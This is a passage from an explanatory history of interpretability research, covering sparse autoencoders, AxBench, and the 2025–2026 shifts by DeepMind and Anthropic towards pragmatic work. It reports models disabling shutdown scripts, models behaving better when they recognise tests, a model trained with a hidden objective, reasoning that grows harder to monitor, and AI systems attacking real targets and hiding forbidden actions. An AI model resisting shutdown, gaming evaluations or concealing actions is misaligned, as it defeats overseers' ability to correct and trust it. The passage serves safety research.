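AxBench appeared almost 16 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and DeepMind's results followed about two months later, two years after Casper had asked for such comparisons. This correction came faster than the one on early AZT, but the tests were also much easier. Researchers didn't have to wait for patients to fall ill, and Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE in about 12 hours on one GPU.

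Some of the delay was avoidable, because linear probes already existed when the SAE papers came out. According to one commenter on the DeepMind post, a MATS project in 2023 had compared several simple methods and found that difference in means worked very well. The project did not include SAEs, which were just emerging, and its results appeared as a single figure in another paper. However, outside researchers had no comparable set of SAEs for a model as large as Gemma 2 9B until DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024. A thorough test might have come several months earlier, but probably not in 2023.

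The people who ran the tests were mostly not opponents of interpretability. Open Philanthropy partly funded AxBench, and Nanda advised its team on choosing SAE features. The team was promoting its own method, but prompting beat that too. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and Engels, so it and DeepMind's own results are not fully independent. If anything, the researchers behind both had reason to hope SAEs would succeed. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the MIT researchers said they "really wanted SAEs to win" and had repeatedly believed early successes that disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

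In the cases of eugenics, the Ames test and AZT, the decisive checks came from institutions outside the movement's control. In interpretability, a team that had put a lot of work into a tool tested it, published a post about its failure and said it would give the tool less priority. LessWrong's editors featured the post partly because it reported negative results. This is good evidence that the community could correct an error about a method. The error was relatively easy to admit, though, because the researchers could move to other interpretability work and keep their jobs, their skills and most of their reasons for doing it.

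### What sparse autoencoders were still good for

SAEs were most useful when researchers did not know what they were looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. It worked because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set included questions. A linear probe could have learned this difference and seemed to detect harm. The team fixed the data before making its comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. However, Kantamneni and Engels could find similar flaws without an SAE by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

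Marks saw more value in cases where researchers can't collect the examples they need. Suppose they want an AI system to report what it believes rather than what it thinks people want to hear. If the two agree in every example people can check, no amount of that data will show which one the system has learned to report. Researchers might be able to find out by looking inside the model.

Marks and his colleagues had tried this on a smaller problem in 2024. A classifier that guessed professions from biographies was relying on gender, and they removed the SAE features related to gender without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later got good results by just deleting the gendered words. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but he still thought the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. Another commenter doubted that such cases would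 come up often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### Whether interpretability could find deception

A month after DeepMind's results, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that if developers could see inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and identify any dangerous knowledge the models have. They could also use AI where the law requires an explanation, as in mortgage decisions. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, and said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive first, so he wanted many more people to work on interpretability.

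Amodei made a strong case that such a scan would be valuable, but a weaker one that researchers could build it in time. His company had a commercial interest in the scan, as the mortgage example shows. A short deadline was also a reason to favour whichever method would work soonest, which might not be interpretability.

In his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda pointed out that current tools miss part of what happens in a model, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. A more capable model might also learn to represent its plans in ways the tools can't read. He had been more optimistic in 2022, but now thought of interpretability as one safeguard among several. He did not think testing a model's behaviour would be reliable enough either.

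Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further the same month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a large network is a complex system, like a brain or the weather, and that nobody should expect to reduce it to a short account of its parts. They said the results were disappointing after more than a decade of effort. They preferred representation engineering, which starts from patterns across a whole network, such as a direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

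Their criticism applies best to the hope of a complete explanation. It applies less to Marks, for instance, who had never relied on one and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a rough version should be useful already. Hendrycks also helped develop representation engineering, but AxBench offers little support for it as a replacement. One of its best-known methods, linear artificial tomography, scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, compared with 0.695 and 0.165 for SAEs. Two even simpler methods, the linear probe and difference in means, did well at detection.

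None of these tests involved a model that was hiding its aims. The closest was an auditing game that Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic reported in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other methods, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the answer. The researchers had taught the model its objective partly through documents that described it. If a model developed a hidden aim by accident, there might be no such documents to search.

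## The largest interpretability teams change course, 2025–2026

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool meant to help reverse-engineer neural networks completely. On 1 December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had given up that goal. It would instead work on practical problems whose solution would help make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) go well. The paper urged other interpretability researchers who shared that aim to do the same. Anthropic's team announced a similar move a year later.

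### Why DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering

Progress towards understanding models completely had disappointed Nanda and his co-authors, and several obstacles showed no sign of going away. SAEs still failed to reproduce part of a model's activity. This part was not just noise, because bigger SAEs found new concepts in what smaller ones had missed. When researchers disabled one component of a network, other components could compensate, which made it hard to tell what the first had been doing. Some researchers had built models designed to be readable, but their methods seemed unlikely to become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

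By late 2025, models had also begun to reason at length, use other software and take many steps in a row. An account of how a model picks its next word explains little about why it deleted the wrong file after an hour's work. But some models now gamed their rewards or behaved differently when they detected a test, so researchers could study problems that had been mostly speculative in 2022.

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs because they might provide a readable version of any model's activity. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether they could. It had designed SAEs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say how low the error had to be or what reducing it made possible. The team called these "significant tactical errors" and thought it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on tasks. It still considered SAEs useful for discovering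 things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

Nanda and colleagues still wanted some people to try to reverse-engineer networks, which they called one bet among several. They said they found it hard to tell whether too many people were making that bet, and that members of the team disagreed about how much basic research to do. They also wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, which counts against slow approaches like complete reverse-engineering, and they particularly valued work that would help if AGI came in two to five years.

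### How a proxy task works

The team's remedy was the proxy task, a measurable task whose success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. The real goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet. A project goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers start with an argument for how their work could reduce risk. For example, developers will need to know whether a future model is aligned before they release it.
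2. They choose a narrower goal that would help, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them.
3. They find a version of the problem in a current model. They might take one that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference.
4. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning. They invent a new method only if these fail.
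5. They look for ways in which they could have succeeded at the task without getting closer to the goal, and change the task if they find one.

Before starting a task, researchers should ask whether success would make them believe they had made progress on the real goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test. A task that passes can still mislead researchers who focus on it too much. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that only catches models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that lied more carefully.

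A proxy task can test how well researchers understand a model. In the auditing game, for example, teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict what a model will do after a small change to its prompt. For those following their curiosity, the team recommended exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task or prediction that would show whether the discovery was real. Anyone who found none could extend the period once, but should then move on.

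In one of the team's own projects, the simplest method was enough: the researchers read the model's written reasoning and changed its instructions, without having to look inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had told it to let them shut it down. Although this looked like self-preservation, the model's reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

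### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team took its main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it a set of alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

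Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to make the model less aware of being tested. Its steering method needs only one pair of prompts that differ in whether the situation looks like a test. Subtracting the model's activity on one from its activity on the other gives a direction,

*v* = *x*(test) − *x*(real).

During the alignment tests, the researchers replaced the model's activity *x* with *x* − α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. With the vector *v* subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of work.

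The rate may have risen from 0% to 8% because the model stopped recognising the tests and behaved as it would have in real use. Or the two prompts may also have differed in some other way, such as how honest the people in them were, so that *v* partly represented honesty. Subtracting *v* would then make the model behave worse even if it still recognised the test. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. One way to check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length. If those raise the rate just as much, the increase has little to do with recognising tests.

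The 8% gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, but it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved for its users, because the tests were artificial. For years people had justified interpretability by saying it would help companies audit models before release. In this case it did, although nobody understood most of what was happening inside the model.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

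On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's whole interpretability team had changed its priorities. According to Lindsey (2026), the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing and on finding out why unwanted behaviour happens. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

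One of Lindsey's reasons was that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will need tools that inspect models' internal activity more than they do now.

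Anthropic also needed to explain incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation had influenced it. Lindsey's team had put a lot of work into these investigations.

About 20 months earlier, Amodei had written of the "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. The new plan is more modest, because a team can find out why a particular model attacked a particular computer without knowing in general how such models work.

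### Correcting a mistake and responding to better models

A research team can change direction because it was wrong or because the world has changed. One way to tell which is to ask whether the old priority would still look mistaken if AI models had stayed as they were in 2023.

| Reason for the change | Team | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reconstruction error did not show that SAEs were more useful | DeepMind | A mistake that the team could have noticed in 2024 |
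| SAE probes did not cope better with unfamiliar data | DeepMind | A reasonable prediction that failed |
| Complete reverse-engineering still looks far off | DeepMind | Slow progress, and models that have become harder to explain |
| Models recognise tests | DeepMind | More capable models |
| Models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning | Anthropic | More capable models |
| AI systems have attacked real targets and hidden disallowed actions | Anthropic | More capable models |

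DeepMind's statement corrects a mistake, since reconstruction error would have been a poor measure of SAEs' usefulness even with the models of 2023. By contrast, someone could accept all of Anthropic's reasons and still think that the long-term plan was right when the team adopted it. MIRI's change in 2023 was similar to Anthropic's in this respect.

Lindsey's reasons need not be excuses, since the incidents happened and a company whose model has attacked someone's computer needs to know why. But a team that changes course to meet new needs has not shown that it would have noticed if its old plan was failing. Nobody can now find out whether Anthropic would have kept to its long-term plan if its models had behaved better.

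The statements also differ on methods. Nanda and colleagues had found that studying a model's internals was not inherently more rigorous than studying what it wrote, and they called reading its reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful". A year later Lindsey was preparing for that method to get worse. These positions are compatible, because the DeepMind team advised using the simplest method that works, and which method that is can change quickly.

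### The dispute over curiosity

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie in 2023, objected to the reasoning in DeepMind's post more than to its projects. He thought people who keep asking how their work will have an impact, or whether it will be useful within ten years, are less likely to make important discoveries. Newton could hardly have predicted how a theory of mechanics would change the world, especially before he had developed it. Ngo believed such advances usually come from open-ended curiosity.

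Ngo regarded complete reverse-engineering as science and pragmatic interpretability as engineering, and he also feared that much of the engineering would turn into persuasion. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests might start as a way to make them safer but end up as a way to get more convincing evidence for politicians and company leaders. It seemed to him that much of the field had given up on solving alignment, and that younger researchers might not know what they had given up.

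Rohin Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. He thought monitoring a model's written reasoning, or controlling a model that might be misaligned, could prevent a catastrophe. Shah is not neutral, since Nanda and colleagues thanked him for having been right about many of their points well before they were. But he identified the main disagreement. Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but only if people "got lucky", and he thought it could easily do harm too. People who agree with Ngo should prefer basic science, while those who expect many small improvements to add up should prefer DeepMind's plan. No one can tell from interpretability's record so far which of them is right.

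Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had also produced much of the AI progress that people now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thought, and that deep learning succeeded by setting that goal aside and pursuing measurable results. This made AI systems far more capable, which suggests that measurable tasks are a good way to make progress on whatever they measure, but it did not make the systems easier to understand.

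Ngo suggested that effective altruism might be partly responsible for the change in attitude, because its members are used to comparing options by their expected impact. If so, a shared moral aim has affected how people choose problems as well as which ones they choose. Nanda and colleagues thought nearly the opposite, that curiosity-driven research was over-represented in interpretability because researchers enjoy it, and that most people in the field were not being pragmatic. Both views were impressions, which somebody could check by counting how many of the fellowship projects Garg collected had a stated, measurable safety task before and after December 2025.

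Lindsey had reservations about proxy tasks. His group at Anthropic, which had five people at the time of DeepMind's post, provided the post's best example but did not quite follow its method. The group started with a question or a strange behaviour and tried whatever seemed interesting until its members understood it. They found measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and they were wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda and colleagues considered the group unusually successful and thought it had good reasons to relax their rules, though they did not expect most readers to have the same reasons.

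This matters most for the two-week limit, which protects researchers from spending a year on work that yields nothing but also favours ideas that show results within that time. Proxy tasks are doable problems in Fujimura's sense, and people may choose them for that reason even when a slower project would be worth more. The DeepMind team accepted that the limit should be longer for some research, such as designing new types of network.

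### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, who had criticised mechanistic interpretability in May, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly when most people do so quietly. But he thought the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", and named Chris Olah, whom he described as a close friend of the community's inner circle. He said the approach had dominated for years and the disappointing result was "entirely foreseeable".

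Hendrycks has a better claim to foresight than most critics. He left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, two years before the first successes with SAEs, and he says he did so because of these doubts. However, the omission was a vague prediction, since it did not specify what would fail or when. The team also concluded only that complete reverse-engineering was too ambitious, and it kept working with models' internals. Hendrycks's preferred alternative did no better than SAEs at steering in AxBench.

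The charge of hero worship is plausible but hard to test. Filan raised the issue of deference in 2020, and studies of what happens after eminent biologists die suggest that a leading figure can discourage outsiders without meaning to. But people had reasons besides Olah's reputation to choose interpretability, including easy experiments and good teaching materials. Deference would be a more convincing explanation if people had kept favoring SAEs after the tests of early 2025, but DeepMind's team did not.

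### The case for reading networks directly

Some researchers kept the older goal of complete understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to DeepMind's post, appeared on LessWrong four days later and received a similar number of votes. In January 2026, another post there presented AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that no one had yet interpreted. A commercial language model has billions, so researchers were still far from understanding one completely.

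A more surprising challenge came from Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition, the overlap of features that SAEs were meant to separate. If features in real networks don't overlap much, researchers have been studying an approximation of something they could have read directly.

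His evidence starts with InceptionV1, the image model in *Zoom In*. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also went back to a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve, but he now says that none do.

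He reports similar results for language models. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He thinks that many apparently unrelated meanings develop from one another as the model learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

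If Cammarata is right, DeepMind's team corrected one mistake but may have made another by judging the whole goal partly on the failure of an unnecessary tool. But he calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for counting two meanings as one. The percentages also measure whether neurons are readable, and Heap and colleagues had found readable features even in random networks. A harder and better test is whether his explanations predict what happens when someone alters the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* still shows that superposition can occur in small networks, whether or not it occurs in InceptionV1.

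### What changed people's minds

The arguments for changing course were several years old. Nanda and colleagues credited nine people with making them earlier, including Casper, Marks, Potts, Lindsey and Jacob Steinhardt, who had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Most of the nine were sympathetic to interpretability or worked on AI safety. The list did not include Hendrycks, the harshest of the well-known critics.

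The team's own experiments seem to have had more effect than the arguments. The day after publishing the post, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which began with the case studies that had influenced his thinking. He and his colleagues also doubted that they could have confidently decided against SAEs without testing them on tasks. This is good evidence that insiders can find their own mistakes, but it also suggests that they gave outsiders' warnings little weight until they saw the failure themselves. The statement came almost three years after Casper began his series and nine months after the team's negative results.

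Engels and Kantamneni, whose tests at MIT had gone against SAEs, both went on to work with the large teams. Engels co-wrote the DeepMind statement, and Kantamneni helped to lead a new project at Anthropic. Reporting negative results did not hurt their careers, and hiring critics makes further criticism more likely.

Training programmes did not simply follow the large teams. MATS had cut interpretability's share of its places before either statement. At Anthropic, which runs its own fellowship, work on features continued well into 2026. In May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) studied how to predict which features would change a model's behaviour when adjusted, in a piece for *Circuits Updates*. In June the same series carried a fellowship project by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) on a new kind of SAE. Continuing this work may have been sensible, because SAEs are still useful for exploring.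 Three or four projects are too few to show what most trainees now do.

### Newer tools and the risk of another bandwagon

Kantamneni's project shows how much habits had changed at Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside a model and describes it in ordinary English. The other is trained to recreate the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recreated numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain useful information.

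Like an SAE, this tool learns by reducing reconstruction error, and nothing in the training requires its descriptions to be true. But the researchers judged it differently, by using it in audits. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Those agents did better than agents with standard methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This addresses a weakness in the earlier auditing game, which people could also win by searching the training documents.

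A newer technique, the J-lens, looks more like the start of a bandwagon. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses it to find the J-space, a small set of patterns inside Claude that are each linked to a word. The patterns can be active when the model is working with a concept it has not written down. To build the J-lens, researchers use the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a model's later activity changes when a number in its earlier activity changes slightly. They average this table over many positions in many texts, and use the result to turn activity in the middle of the model into readable words.

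Outside researchers soon published an improved version called the R-lens. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had combined that improvement with their own in the J++ lens, a fellowship project also published in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text give very noisy tables that spoil the average, so the J++ lens sorts the model's activity into groups, calculates a table for each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. Anyone already using the J-lens can swap in the J++ lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released their code and a demonstration that runs in a browser.

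In Fujimura's account, the same combination of a theory and ready-made techniques drew cancer researchers to oncogenes. Three versions of the lens in about three months, two of them from Anthropic, are too few to call a bandwagon. The main result for the J++ lens is that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens and the R-lens do. That is a reason for caution, because early SAE papers also compared SAEs with other SAEs. Researchers should find out soon whether any of these lenses beats a linear probe, or simply asking the model, on a task that matters for safety.

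"Pragmatic interpretability" could also become a fashion. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, published just over two weeks after DeepMind's post, listed it as a separate research agenda. Several of the people listed under it were already doing such work, so the entry mainly shows that the name caught on. Pragmatic interpretability would be a fashion if researchers began choosing the tasks that were easiest to measure and calling them proxy tasks without saying what they were proxies for.

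### Replication and review

Proxy tasks help a team notice its own mistakes, but they don't require anyone else to check the work. Nanda and colleagues recommended that researchers try to disprove their own results and talk regularly to someone outside the project. In 2026 Orgad and colleagues asked for comparisons with standard methods, and Navaie searched alignment papers for mentions of outside checks and found none.

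There are some signs of better practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for popular open models, so outsiders can test it. With the R-lens, outsiders found a weakness in a company's method within months, and the company adopted their improvement. LessWrong's yearly review, in which readers reassess older posts, is the closest existing practice to continuous review. Filan's criticism of Olah's programme was one such review. But readers can vote for a post without repeating any of its experiments, and there is little evidence that companies or conferences now require replication.

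The change of direction may make replication harder. Researchers at Stanford, Bristol and MIT could test SAEs because Gemma and Pythia are open models, which anyone can download. The increase from 0% to 8% happened inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only Anthropic can repeat that experiment or its investigations of real incidents. When Palisade reported that Codex models still resisted shutdown, DeepMind's team could only guess at the reason, because OpenAI does not release those models. Outsiders can train an open model to recognise tests and see if the same steering method works on it, but this would check only the method, not what Anthropic found in Claude.
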